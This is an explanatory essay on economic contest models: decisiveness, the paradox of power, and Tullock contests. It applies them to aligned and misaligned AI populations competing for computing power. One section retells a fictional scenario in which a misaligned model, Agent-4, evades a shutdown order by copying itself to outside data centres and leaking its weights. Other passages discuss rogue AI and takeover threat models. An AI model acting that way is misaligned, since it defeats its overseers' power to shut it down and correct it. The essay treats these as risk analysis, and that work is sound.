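# When conflict becomes decisive enough to eliminate the weaker side: contest models and their application to AI systems

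## Contests, decisiveness and four meanings of elimination

In economics, a contest is an interaction in which two or more parties expend effort or resources against one another to win a prize or a larger share of some income. War is the plainest case, but lawsuits, strikes, lobbying and election campaigns have the same structure. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) also includes rivalries between siblings and between spouses. In ordinary production, inputs such as a firm's labour and machinery work together, whereas in a contest each side's effort works against the other's, as when opposing litigants spend money on lawyers. Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (2025) bases its definition of conflict on this difference.

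The models go back to Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1954 put the choice between producing goods and seizing them into an economic model, but almost no one followed him. The subject grew only after Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying in the 1960s and Jack Hirshleifer's on war in the 1980s. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer thought the theory should answer, among other questions, whether conflict tends to help the side that starts out better off: "will the rich become richer and the poor poorer?" In many of these models, the answer depends on a single number, the decisiveness of the conflict. That number also affects when the poorer side disappears altogether, and what would happen if two populations of AI systems with opposed goals fought over the world's computing power.

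### From effort to outcome

The central piece of any contest model is the contest success function, a formula that turns the efforts of the two sides into their chances of winning. The chances must add up to one, and more effort by one side must raise its own chance and lower its opponent's. The most common version is the ratio form, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of efforts raised to a power *m*:

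$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^m \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad p_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m}$$

Here *C* is a side's effort and *p* is its chance of winning. The ratio form is popular partly because it is convenient, but it also has theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the known justifications for contest functions into four types, and the ratio form follows from all four.

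The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a spending advantage affects the chance of winning. If one side spends twice as much as the other, its chance of winning is 67% at *m* = 1, 80% at *m* = 2 and 94% at *m* = 4.

| Ratio of efforts | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 51% | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% | 94% |
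| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

As *m* goes to infinity, the larger force is certain to win, however small its lead. Hirshleifer points out that this limit reproduces Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat, in which the stronger army always wins.

When *m* is 1 or less, each additional unit of effort adds less to a side's chance of winning than the one before. When *m* is above 1, each unit at first adds more than the one before, until the side's chance of winning reaches 25% at *m* = 2 or 37.5% at *m* = 4. A side facing a much larger effort therefore gains almost nothing from a small one, and has reason either to make a large effort or to stay out.

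*p* can be either a side's probability of winning the whole prize or the share of the prize it receives. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) note in *Economics of Conflict* that a side that cares only about its average winnings has no reason to prefer one to the other. The difference is large for elimination, because a side that receives a 6% share has something to rebuild from, while a side with a 6% chance of winning everything is left with nothing 94% of the time.

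The parameter *m* has several names in the literature. Hirshleifer introduced it as the "mass effect parameter", and Garfinkel and Skaperdas prefer "effectiveness", which is easily confused with the bias discussed next. Economists had worked out the effects of a high or low *m* in detail well before anyone had measured it in a real conflict. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote that they knew of no empirical estimates of these functions.

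### Decisiveness is not bias

Two sides that spend the same amount need not have the same chance. A defender often has an edge over an attacker, and Skaperdas and Vaidya mention superior military technology and favourable geography as other sources of one. They write the edge as a weight, *ψ*, between zero and one:

$$p_1 = \frac{\psi\, C_1^m}{\psi\, C_1^m + (1-\psi)\, C_2^m}$$

At *ψ* = 1/2 the contest favors neither side. At *ψ* = 2/3 side 1 wins two times in three when efforts are equal, whatever the value of *m*. Bias (*ψ*) favors a particular side, whereas decisiveness (*m*) magnifies a lead in effort whichever side holds it.

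A fixed defensive advantage offsets less of a spending gap as decisiveness (*m*) rises. If the richer side spends twice as much but the poorer side has a two-to-one weight in its favour, the chances are even at *m* = 1. The richer side wins 67% of the time at *m* = 2 and 89% at *m* = 4.

An advantage in quality can instead be represented by multiplying each side's effort by an effectiveness coefficient before applying the exponent, an option Hirshleifer mentions. If the poorer side exerts half as much effort but each unit is twice as effective, the chances are even at every value of *m*. So it matters whether a weaker party's claimed advantage multiplies its forces or only shifts the odds.

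### Why the poorer side often gains

In the models, each side chooses its own effort, knowing that the other is choosing too. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts at which neither side could do better by changing its own alone. Suppose two equal sides contest a prize worth 100 at *m* = 1. If both spend 25, each has an even chance of winning and expects a net gain of 25. A side that alone raised its spending to 30 would expect about 24.5, and one that cut it to 20 would expect about 24.4, so neither has a reason to change. Both would be better off sharing the prize unarmed, at 50 each. But in the ratio form, the smallest effort against an unarmed opponent wins the whole prize, so mutual disarmament is never an equilibrium.

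When two sides with unequal resources fight, the poorer side often ends with a better relative position than it began with, which Hirshleifer named the paradox of power. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) summarizes the explanation, which is that poorer contenders have a rational motive to fight harder. Imagine that each side divides its resources between producing and fighting, that all production goes into a common pool, and that fighting decides how the two sides split the pool. If both put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, the poorer side has more to gain by shifting one more unit from production to fighting. That unit is a larger proportional addition to its smaller force, so it raises its share of the pool by more. The poorer side also loses less from the output it gives up, because it would have kept only a small part of that output anyway.

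Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, describes the poorer side's fighting as a way to "tax" its rival's production, and quotes Hirshleifer's examples of the Vietnam War and the poor nomadic tribes that preyed on rich cities. In the strong form of the paradox the two sides end with equal incomes, while in the weak form their incomes remain unequal, but less so than their resources were. The next section derives both forms. Both depend on how decisive the conflict is, and Durham and colleagues state that once decisiveness is high enough, the richer side gains instead.

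### Four things that "losing" can mean

The models contain at least four outcomes that could count as eliminating the weaker side. Each has its own threshold, and a side can cross one threshold while remaining far from the others.

The mildest meaning of elimination is the all-in corner, where the poorer side puts everything into fighting and produces nothing. In the model with a common pool, at *m* = 1, Caruso puts the threshold at a resource ratio of three, so a side with less than a third of its rival's resources goes all in. That side may still be catching up. With resources of four to one, the richer side puts about 31% of its resources into fighting and the poorer side puts in 100%. The poorer side then gets 45% of total income, though it started with 20% of the resources.

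Loss of relative position means that the poorer side's share of income falls below its original share of resources, so the paradox of power fails. At *m* = 1, resource inequality alone does not cause this, as the four-to-one case shows. Loss of position requires higher decisiveness, and how much higher depends on how unequal the sides are. A side can lose relative position and still survive, for example if its share falls from 40% to 30% and stays there.

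Submission is almost the opposite of the all-in corner: the weaker side puts nothing into fighting. Whether that can be an equilibrium depends heavily on the formula. In the ratio form, a side that puts nothing into fighting loses the whole prize if its opponent puts in anything. Hirshleifer regarded this as a flaw, because real nations do sometimes surrender, and showed that one-sided submission can be an equilibrium if the outcome depends on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio. A side may surrender because the victor rarely gets everything, since finding and extracting every last possession takes resources even when nobody resists. The side that submits may survive for as long as the victor finds the remainder not worth collecting. Whether a side submits depends on the resources fighting would use up relative to how much it values the prize, and these can differ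 between opponents with identical resources.

Extinction is the only one of the four meanings in which the weaker side ceases to exist. This can happen in two ways. Its resources can shrink towards zero over repeated rounds, as each defeat leaves it weaker for the next, or its income can fall below its viability minimum, the least it needs to survive. According to Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), a system without a ruler survives only if decisiveness is low enough to prevent the first and incomes stay above the viability minimum.

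The second route depends little on who is winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas calculate that in the common-pool model at *m* = 1, two equal sides each spend half their resources on fighting, which leaves each with half its peacetime income. If each needs 60% of that income to survive, both die, even though neither has fallen behind the other.

On the first route, the critical value in Hirshleifer's model is *m* = 1, but this depends on treating each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, replaced the two actors with groups whose members each decide how much to contribute, and found that fighting and production can continue side by side at decisiveness above one, although the balance becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. A threshold taken from one of these models should therefore be stated together with the model's assumptions.

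### Two populations of AI systems

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list conflict as one of three basic ways in which groups of AI systems can fail, along with miscoordination and collusion. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures, 2026) describes such a conflict in a fictional scenario set in 2027. The leading company's best model, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals opposed to those of its makers. A rival company's model, Elara-3, looks more trustworthy the longer people test it. The US government orders Agent-4 shut down and transfers most of the leading company's computing power to the rival. Agent-4 meanwhile copies itself to a few crypto-mining farms and regional data centres, then leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that other governments will run it. Within about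 two months, Agent-4 has gone from the strongest position in the race to evading shutdown and looking for hosts.

The following sections apply the models to a simplified version of this case. Two populations of AI systems, one aligned with people and one not, hold unequal shares of the available computing power. Each can use its share productively, such as for research or paid work, or use it against the other through hacking, undercutting or armed force. The resource ratio is the larger share divided by the smaller. Treating each population as a single actor is a strong assumption, and Hausken's result is a reason to be cautious about it.

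Either the aligned or the misaligned side may be the weaker one. The essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington in which the players shut down every server they could and were left facing a very capable rogue system that had almost no resources, hidden on a few computers. *The Polarity Problem* describes the reverse, a thought experiment in which only one in ten artificial general intelligences has values aligned with humanity's. If all of them had equal resources and committed the same fraction to the fight, the aligned minority would win 10% of the time at *m* = 1 and about 1% of the time at *m* = 2. The same formula applies in both cases, so high decisiveness helps people only when the aligned side is the stronger one.

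*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* also takes up the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", that aligned systems can fight for control just as well as rogue ones. The contest then becomes "a numbers game". The assumption removes the bias but doesn't determine *m*, which greatly affects the outcome. If both sides commit the same fraction of their resources, a side with 60% of the computing power has a 60% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and an 84% chance at *m* = 4.

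The assumption may also fail. The essay raises the concern that people will insist on AI systems that follow simple instructions predictably, and will hesitate to delegate a fight to systems that act at superhuman speed. If that caution halved what the aligned side could do with each unit of computing power, having twice its rival's computing power would give it no advantage.

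## The shared-income model: where the paradox of power stops

Hirshleifer set out the model with a common pool in 1988 and used it in 1991 to name the paradox of power. The two sides produce the income they fight over, so any resources a side puts into fighting reduce that income. The richer side therefore has a reason to stop short of crushing its rival, and the poorer side keeps some income at any finite decisiveness. The richer side can still increase its relative advantage, but if total income is the sum of the two sides' outputs, this happens only when decisiveness is above 3.

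### The model

Side 1 has resources *R*₁ and side 2, the poorer one, has *R*₂. Each puts an amount *C* into fighting, and every unit it has left makes one unit of output. With the ratio form, the pool, *Y*, and the two incomes are:

$$Y = (R_1 - C_1) + (R_2 - C_2), \qquad I_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m}\,Y, \qquad I_2 = \frac{C_2^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m}\,Y$$

Each side cares only about its own income, *I*, and both sides choose once, at the same time. For two populations of AI systems, the shared pool would be the income of an economy in which both work. Fighting decides who gets that income but doesn't change how much computing power each side has. The assumption of a shared pool fits badly if either side can keep its output out of the other's reach.

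Caruso gives the solution for *m* = 1. Wittenberg's *To Prey or Not to Prey?* says that Hirshleifer resorted to simulations for other values. It solves a more general version of the model algebraically for any *m* when both sides produce something. The thresholds below follow from the equations above, each in a few lines of algebra.

### Equal efforts and equal incomes

If a side raises its fighting effort by 1%, its share of the pool grows by *m* times its rival's share, in percent. At *m* = 1, with the pool split evenly, that is a gain of half a percent. The cost is that the pool shrinks by the resources the side has moved out of production. Each side does best where the proportional gain equals the proportional loss, which for side 1 means *m* times side 2's share equals *C*₁/*Y*. Multiplying both sides by *Y* gives a simple rule:

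$$C_1 = m\,I_2, \qquad C_2 = m\,I_1$$

Each side's fighting effort equals *m* times its rival's income. If side 1 fought harder than side 2, this rule would require side 2 to have the higher income. But the contest success function gives the higher income to whoever fights harder. Both can be true only if the efforts are equal, and then the incomes are equal too:

$$C_1 = C_2 = \frac{m}{2(m+1)}(R_1+R_2), \qquad I_1 = I_2 = \frac{R_1+R_2}{2(m+1)}$$

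This is the strong form of the paradox of power. Only the sum of the two sides' resources appears in these formulas, so it doesn't matter who started with more. Decisiveness changes how much the two sides spend on fighting but not how they divide the rest. Together they spend *m*/(*m* + 1) of all resources on fighting, which is half at *m* = 1 and four fifths at *m* = 4.

With resources of 6 and 4 at *m* = 1, each side fights with 2.5 and receives 2.5. At *m* = 4 each fights with 4 and receives 1. The poorer side then has nothing left for production, so it is at the limit of what it can match. In general, the poorer side can afford the equal effort only if

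$$\frac{R_1}{R_2} \le \frac{m+2}{m}$$

This limit is 3, the critical ratio that Caruso gives, at *m* = 1, and it falls to 2 at *m* = 2 and 1.5 at *m* = 4. As conflict becomes more decisive, the strong paradox fails at smaller inequalities.

Moving first gives no advantage in this range. Wittenberg recounts that Hirshleifer was surprised to find the same outcome when he solved a version in which one side commits its forces before the other. When a rival fights harder, a side has a reason to fight harder too, because its share is under threat, and a reason to fight less, because the pool is smaller. In the algebra, these two reasons cancel exactly at equal efforts, so a first mover cannot get its opponent to fight either more or less.

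### The all-in corner

Beyond the limit, the poorer side puts all its resources into fighting, and only the richer side produces. The two sides never both put everything into fighting, because there would then be no income to share. Wittenberg points out that a side whose opponent produces nothing would rather produce something and keep a small share of it.

The richer side still follows its rule, *C*₁ = *m* *I*₂. Write *r* for the resource ratio and *x* for the richer side's fighting effort divided by the poorer side's. Substituting *C*₂ = *R*₂ into the rule gives

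$$x^{m+1} + (m+1)\,x = m\,r$$

This equation has exactly one positive solution for *x*, and the ratio of the two incomes is then *x*ᵐ. The rule also gives the poorer side's income, as *x*/*m* times its own resources.

With resources of 8 and 1 and *m* = 1, the equation becomes *x*² + 2*x* = 8, so *x* = 2. The richer side puts 2 into fighting and 6 into production, while the poorer side puts its entire 1 into fighting. The richer side takes two thirds of the pool, so the incomes are 4 and 2. The poorer side gets twice what it could have made by working undisturbed, and the ratio between the two sides falls from 8:1 in resources to 2:1 in income, which is the weak form of the paradox.

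With resources of 10.5 to 1 at *m* = 4, the equation is *x*⁵ + 5*x* = 42, and *x* is again 2. The richer side puts 2 into fighting and 8.5 into production. Putting twice as much into fighting as its rival now gives it odds of 16 to 1, so the incomes are 8 and 0.5. The poorer side ends up with half of what it could have produced alone, and its rival, which started 10.5 times as rich, is now 16 times as rich.

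In the second case the richer side could reduce its rival's share further, but its own income would fall. If it put 3 into fighting instead of 2, the poorer side would get barely 1% of the pool, but the pool would shrink from 8.5 to 7.5 and the richer side's income would drop from 8 to about 7.4. A richer side willing to give up income to destroy its rival would fight harder than the model predicts. The model therefore understates the danger to the weaker side if the stronger one has a goal beyond its own income, which could well be true of AI populations with opposed goals.

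An all-in corner can also arise when the prize comes from outside, but under different conditions. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyze two nations fighting over an external resource at *m* = 1. If they are equally skilled at fighting, the poorer nation puts all its resources into the fight when those resources are worth less than a quarter of the prize. If both nations are below a quarter, both do so, and their rewards are proportional to their resources. The paradox then disappears without any increase in decisiveness.

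### When the richer side gains ground

The weak paradox holds as long as the income ratio, *x*ᵐ, is smaller than the resource ratio, *r*. Replacing *r* with its value from the corner equation and simplifying turns this into a condition on *x* alone:

$$x^m - m\,x^{m-1} + (m+1) > 0$$

For *m* above 1, the left side is smallest at *x* = *m* − 1, where it equals (*m* + 1) − (*m* − 1)ᵐ⁻¹. The weak paradox therefore fails for some resource ratios only if

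$$(m-1)^{m-1} > m+1$$

Both sides of this inequality equal 4 when *m* = 3. A side that starts eight times as rich then ends exactly eight times as rich, and from every other unequal starting point the poorer side gains ground. The richer side can gain ground only when *m* is above 3, so 3 is the threshold for the high decisiveness that Durham and colleagues mention.

Even then, it gains only over a range of resource ratios. At *m* = 4 that range runs from about 2.2 to about 235.

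| *m* | Incomes are equal up to a resource ratio of | Richer side gains ground between | Poorer side earns more than it could alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | never | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | never | 7 |
| 3 | 1.67 | never | 31 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 and 235 | 261 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.7 and about 3,100 | about 3,130 |

The range has an upper end because a much richer side already has almost the whole pool, so it has little left to win by fighting. At very high resource ratios, the income ratio grows roughly as the resource ratio raised to the power *m*/(*m* + 1). At *m* = 4, a tenfold increase in the resource ratio multiplies the income ratio by only about 6.3. At 300 to 1, the poorer side starts with 0.33% of the resources and ends with 0.35% of the income. Its relative position has improved slightly, but it still won't survive if it needs more than that.

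The loss of position also has a maximum. The income ratio exceeds the resource ratio by the largest factor when the income ratio equals *m*² − 1. At *m* = 4, this means an income ratio of 15 and a resource ratio of about 9.8, so the richer side's lead grows by a factor of about 1.5. The example with 10.5 to 1 is close to this worst case. At *m* = 10, the lead can grow by a factor of up to 5.7.

The last column of the table compares the poorer side's income with what it would make if nobody fought and each side kept its own output. At the corner, the poorer side's income is *x*/*m* times its resources, so it earns more than it would without fighting only when *x* is greater than *m*. For *m* of 1 or more, this requires a resource ratio above *m*ᵐ + *m* + 1. The poorer side can therefore gain a larger share and still have less income than it would without fighting. At *m* = 2 and a resource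 ratio of 4, for example, its share rises from 20% of resources to 30% of income, but it ends up with less than it could have produced alone.

This affects who would want an agreement under which both sides disarm and keep what they make. With resources of 8 to 1 at *m* = 1, the poorer side would refuse, because its income would fall from 2 to 1. With resources of 10.5 to 1 at *m* = 4, both sides would gain, with the richer side's income rising from 8 to 10.5 and the poorer side's from 0.5 to 1. Higher decisiveness can therefore give a weak side and a strong one a common interest in disarming, but it does nothing to make the agreement hold.

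### Very high decisiveness

For any fixed inequality, the poorer side's share of income falls towards zero as *m* rises. The fall is gradual.

| Resource ratio | Poorer side's share of resources | Share of income at *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 45% | 30% | 15% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 30% | 15% | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 10% | 3.0% | 0.85% | 0.19% |

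When *m* is large, the richer side needs only a small lead in fighting effort to take nearly everything, so it has no reason to build a larger one. As *m* grows, its effort falls towards the poorer side's, *x* approaches 1, and the poorer side's income approaches 1/*m* of its own resources. At *m* = 100, a side with a tenth of its rival's resources would still get about 0.12% of total income, or roughly 1% of what it could have produced alone.

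The poorer side gets nothing only in the limit, where the larger force always wins. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2017) turned this limit into a laboratory game in *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*. Players with unequal access to productive resources choose how much to spend on conflict, and whoever spends more wins. In a companion game, relative spending only changes each player's odds of winning.

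The poorer side never stops fighting at any finite *m*, however badly it is doing. In the 10.5-to-1 example, it puts all its resources into fighting and receives an income of 0.5. If it moved half of them into production, its rival would be putting four times as much into fighting, the odds would rise to 256 to 1, and its income would fall to about 0.035. If it stopped fighting altogether, it would get nothing. A side making very little effort always gains by fighting more, because a 1% increase in effort raises its share by almost *m* percent and barely reduces output. In a contest for an outside prize, by contrast, a side that withdraws keeps the resources it has not used.

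The shared-income model can produce heavy losses when conflict is highly decisive, but it cannot produce submission. It also cannot show a side being worn down over time, because each side's resources are fixed and the two sides fight over a single round of income.

### Advantages in production and in fighting

So far, the sides have differed only in how many resources they have. In Wittenberg's version, they can also differ in how productively they use them. A side that produces more per unit of resources gives up more output when it diverts resources to fighting, so it fights less and receives a smaller share. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also cite findings that a party's share can fall as its productivity rises.

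The same kind of calculation gives the size of the effect. If two sides have equal resources but one is twice as productive, then at *m* = 1 the more productive side puts about 71% as much into fighting as its rival does and gets 41% of the income. At *m* = 4 it gets 36%. Applied to AI, an aligned population that businesses trusted with more valuable work could get a smaller share of the income than an equally large misaligned one, because fighting would take more valuable resources away from production. This result depends on all output going into the pool. A productive side that could protect part of its output would lose less.

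Better fighting technology helps its owner, but by less than the contest success function alone would suggest. Suppose each unit of one side's effort counts double. At *m* = 2, equal effort would give that side four times its rival's income. But the rival responds by putting more resources into fighting, and the better-equipped side puts in less. If the two have equal resources, the better-equipped side gets only about 1.6 times its rival's income. The rival can compensate this way only while it has resources left to move into fighting, so the same technological lead is worth more against an opponent that already puts everything into fighting.

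Wittenberg's main concern is how much the two sides waste between them. Losses are smallest when fighting has little effect on the shares, or when it has a large effect but one side has become marginal. The corner equation shows the second case. At *m* = 4, evenly matched sides lose 80% of potential output to fighting, but the loss falls to 26% when one side has 10.5 times the other's resources, and to about 4% when it has 100 times. A sharp fall in losses may therefore mean that one side has nearly disappeared rather than that the two sides have reconciled.

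### When each side's output needs the other's

The results so far assume that the two sides' outputs add up. Often they are worth more in combination, as they would be if one population of AI systems designed chips and the other ran the factories. Hirshleifer's model allows for this with a more general production function, of which Caruso uses the additive case. It can be written with a complementarity parameter, *s*:

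$$Y = \left(E_1^{1/s} + E_2^{1/s}\right)^s$$

*E* is the amount a side puts into production. At *s* = 1 the outputs simply add up. The higher *s* is, the more each side's work raises the value of the other's.

When *s* is above 1, the poorer side no longer puts all its resources into fighting. If it produced nothing, a small first contribution, combined with its rival's much larger one, would add so much to the pool that the poorer side would gain even if its share were small.

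The strong paradox disappears as well. The richer side already puts a lot into production, so its last unit there adds relatively little, and moving that unit into fighting is cheap. For the poorer side the same move is expensive. The richer side therefore fights harder in absolute terms and gets the larger income, however small its initial lead. The exact relation is

$$\left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{m+1} = \left(\frac{E_1}{E_2}\right)^{(s-1)/s}$$

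For example, when the two sides have resources of 68 and 13, with *m* = 1 and *s* = 2, the richer side puts 20 into fighting and 48 into production, while the poorer side puts 10 into fighting and 3 into production. Their combined output is 75, more than the 51 units they put into production, and they divide it 50 to 25. With additive production, the same resources would have given an income ratio of about 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. So complementarity reduces the poorer side's relative gain, but that side still receives 25, compared with the 13 it could have made alone.

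Complementarity also lowers the decisiveness at which the richer side gains ground. When the two sides' outputs are simply added together, sides that start out nearly equal end up exactly equal unless *m* is very large. With complementary production, the richer of two nearly equal sides increases its lead once (*s* − 1)*m*² exceeds *s*(*m* + 1). The threshold for *m* is about 2.7 at *s* = 2 and falls towards 1.6 as *s* becomes very large. Two equal sides spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, *m*/(*m* + 1), whatever the value of *s*, so the model gives little support to the idea that sides that depend on each other fight less.

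### The 1998 experiment

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects. They examined whether people would fight as much as the Nash equilibrium predicts or hold back and share a larger pool, and whether the paradox of power would hold. Some subjects faced the same partner throughout, while others met a different one each round.

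Choices in the experiment were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) cites the experiment as support for the paradox of power.

Subjects cooperated somewhat more than the equilibrium predicts. The deviations from equilibrium were larger when partners stayed together. They were also larger in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole, so experience moved people away from the equilibrium. When one partner deviated, the other tended to deviate in the same direction. Durham and colleagues think the subjects may have been learning to cooperate.

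Restraint of this kind need not undermine the model's predictions about relative position. In the ratio form, the shares depend only on the ratio of efforts, so if both sides halve their fighting, they divide a larger pool in the same proportions. With equal resources at *m* = 1, total income would rise from half of all resources to three quarters. The predictions about each side's income are less secure, because they depend on the level of fighting.

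People sometimes spend more on a contest than theory predicts. Baik and colleagues had groups of three bid for a fixed prize of 180 tokens, where the equilibrium bid was 40. The groups stayed together for 25 rounds, yet bids averaged 46 tokens with a budget of 90, 70 with a budget of 180 and 46 with a budget of 540. In theory the budget should have made no difference, since even the smallest was more than twice the equilibrium bid. Baik and colleagues suggest that a large budget made people feel rich enough to care less about winning. The experiment didn't test the paradox, because all three members of a group had the same budget. But the strong paradox requires a rich side and a poor one to spend the same amount on fighting, and these results suggest that how much people spend depends on how rich they are, even when the prize stays the same. If wealth made the richer side less willing to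 fight, the poorer side would gain more than the model predicts, but an AI system's desire for resources might not fade in the same way.

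## Contests for a fixed prize: when the weaker side stops competing

In the shared-income model, the poorer side never stops fighting. Withdrawing can make sense, however, when the prize comes from outside and each side keeps whatever it does not spend. This is the case for companies competing for a government contract, and for two populations of AI systems competing for a newly built data centre, provided the computing power they already hold is not at stake. The standard model of such contests is Gordon Tullock's, published in 1980. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, recall that he meant it to fit a court trial or "any other two-party conflict".

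In Tullock's model, the weaker side starts to withdraw when decisiveness reaches a level between 1 and 2, but only some of the time. Its expected gain falls to zero, but it keeps a reasonable chance of winning however decisive the contest becomes.

### Lower valuations and higher costs

Side 1 values the prize at *V*₁ and side 2, the weaker one, values it at *V*₂. Each side wants the largest expected gain after subtracting its effort:

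$$U_1 = p_1V_1 - C_1, \qquad U_2 = p_2V_2 - C_2, \qquad v = \frac{V_2}{V_1} \le 1$$

The chances *p* follow the ratio form, as before. The smaller *v* is, the more unequal the sides are.

Higher costs have the same effect as a lower valuation. If each unit of effort costs side 2 *c*, its gain is *p*₂*V*₂ − *cC*₂. Dividing by *c* gives *p*₂(*V*₂/*c*) − *C*₂, and the same effort maximizes both expressions. Doubling the cost per unit therefore has the same effect as halving the value of the prize. *Success in contests* (Levine and Mattozzi, 2021) uses this equivalence in a much more general model, measuring all costs relative to the value of the prize. Suppose an aligned population must pass every move through human reviewers, and so needs twice the computing power to achieve the same effect. It will compete as if *v* were 1/2, even if the data centre is worth the same to both populations.

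The weaker side cannot reverse this by committing so much effort that its rival gives up. Levine and Mattozzi prove that if both sides choose their effort at the same time and one side's costs are a fixed fraction of the other's, the lower-cost side always has the larger net gain relative to how much it values the prize.

### The threshold for competing with certainty

As in the shared-income model, raising effort by 1% raises a side's chance of winning by *m* times its rival's chance, in percent. At the best effort, this gain just equals the extra cost, so:

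$$C_1 = m\,p_1p_2V_1, \qquad C_2 = m\,p_1p_2V_2$$

Both sides spend the same fraction of their own valuation. The ratio of their efforts is therefore the ratio of their valuations, which gives the odds directly:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{1}{v^m}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{v^m}{1+v^m}$$

If the prize is worth 100 to side 1 and 50 to side 2, then at *m* = 1 they spend 22.2 and 11.1. Side 2 wins one time in three and expects a net gain of 5.6. If both sides had valued the prize at 100, each would have spent 25, so the inequality reduces effort on both sides. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The usual explanation, as Drugov and Ryvkin give it, is that a weaker contestant gets less from each unit of effort and cuts back, which lets the stronger one cut back too. They also argue that the effect is not general enough to be a standard objection to unequal contests.

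These efforts form an equilibrium only if neither side would do better by spending nothing, which guarantees a gain of zero. Substituting side 2's effort into its gain gives *U*₂ = *p*₂*V*₂(1 − *m* *p*₁). This is negative once *m* times the stronger side's chance exceeds one, so side 2 competes with certainty only if

$$m \le 1 + v^m$$

The corresponding condition for side 1 is always easier to meet.

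Above *m* = 1, an effort that is better than slightly larger or smaller ones must also be compared with very different ones. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, give a short proof that none of these is better. The return on each additional unit of effort rises and then falls, so zero is the only alternative that needs checking. Their model gives both sides the same valuation and makes the contest biased instead, but rescaling the efforts turns one version into the other.

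The threshold is 2 for equal sides and falls towards 1 as they become more unequal.

| *v* | Weaker side always competes up to *m* = | Its chance of winning at *m* = 1 | At the threshold | At *m* = 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3/4 | 1.63 | 43% | 39% | 38% |
| 1/2 | 1.38 | 33% | 28% | 25% |
| 1/4 | 1.19 | 20% | 16% | 13% |
| 1/10 | 1.08 | 9% | 8% | 5% |

*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same threshold as a minimum chance of winning. When *m* is above 1, competing is worthwhile only for a side whose chance is at least (*m* − 1)/*m*, which is one third at *m* = 1.5. As its prospects worsen, a side reduces its effort until its chance of winning falls to this minimum, then drops out abruptly. At *m* = 1 or below there is no minimum, and a side with poor prospects still makes a small effort.

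Bias can also push a side below the minimum. When both sides have equal valuations, a two-to-one advantage for the defender lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.5. If the weaker side has that advantage instead, it keeps competing up to a higher threshold, which at *v* = 1/2 rises from 1.38 to about 1.64.

### Competing some of the time

Just above the threshold, the weaker side competes with some probability *q* in equilibrium and otherwise spends nothing, while the stronger side commits a fixed effort without knowing whether it will meet opposition. Economists call this a semi-mixed equilibrium because only one side randomizes. If the weaker side always competed, it would make a loss on average. But if it always stayed out, the stronger side would cut its effort to almost nothing, and the weaker side could then win the prize with a small effort.

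Two conditions determine *q*. When the weaker side competes, it must choose the effort that maximizes its expected gain, and that maximum gain must be exactly zero, since otherwise it would always compete or never compete. These conditions put its chance of winning, when it competes, at the minimum (*m* − 1)/*m*. Under the ratio form, its effort is then (*m* − 1)^(1/*m*) times the stronger side's.

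The stronger side's additional effort is useful only when the weaker side turns up. It therefore spends *q* times what it would spend against a certain opponent with the same chances, which makes the ratio of efforts *v*/*q*. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

$$q = v\,(m-1)^{-1/m}$$

*q* falls from 1 at the threshold to *v* at *m* = 2. With valuations of 100 and 50 at *m* = 1.6, the stronger side always spends 25.8. The weaker side competes 69% of the time, and when it does, it spends 18.8 and wins 37.5% of the time, so it wins about 26% of all contests.

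Several economists contributed to this solution. In *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, Ewerhart (2015) credits David Pérez-Castrillo and Thierry Verdier (1992) and Kofi Nti (1999) with the explicit results for lower decisiveness. In *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, Wang (2010) constructed equilibria, including the semi-mixed ones, for two unequal contestants at every positive *m*. In *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, Ewerhart (2017) proved that the equilibrium is unique for every *m* up to 2, and Feng and Lu (2017) addressed uniqueness for intermediate values of *m* in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in two-player asymmetric Tullock contests with intermediate discriminatory power*.

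### Decisiveness of two and above

When *m* is above 2, the minimum chance of winning, (*m* − 1)/*m*, is more than one half. Two sides cannot both have more than an even chance, so no equilibrium exists in which both choose a fixed effort, and both must randomize instead.

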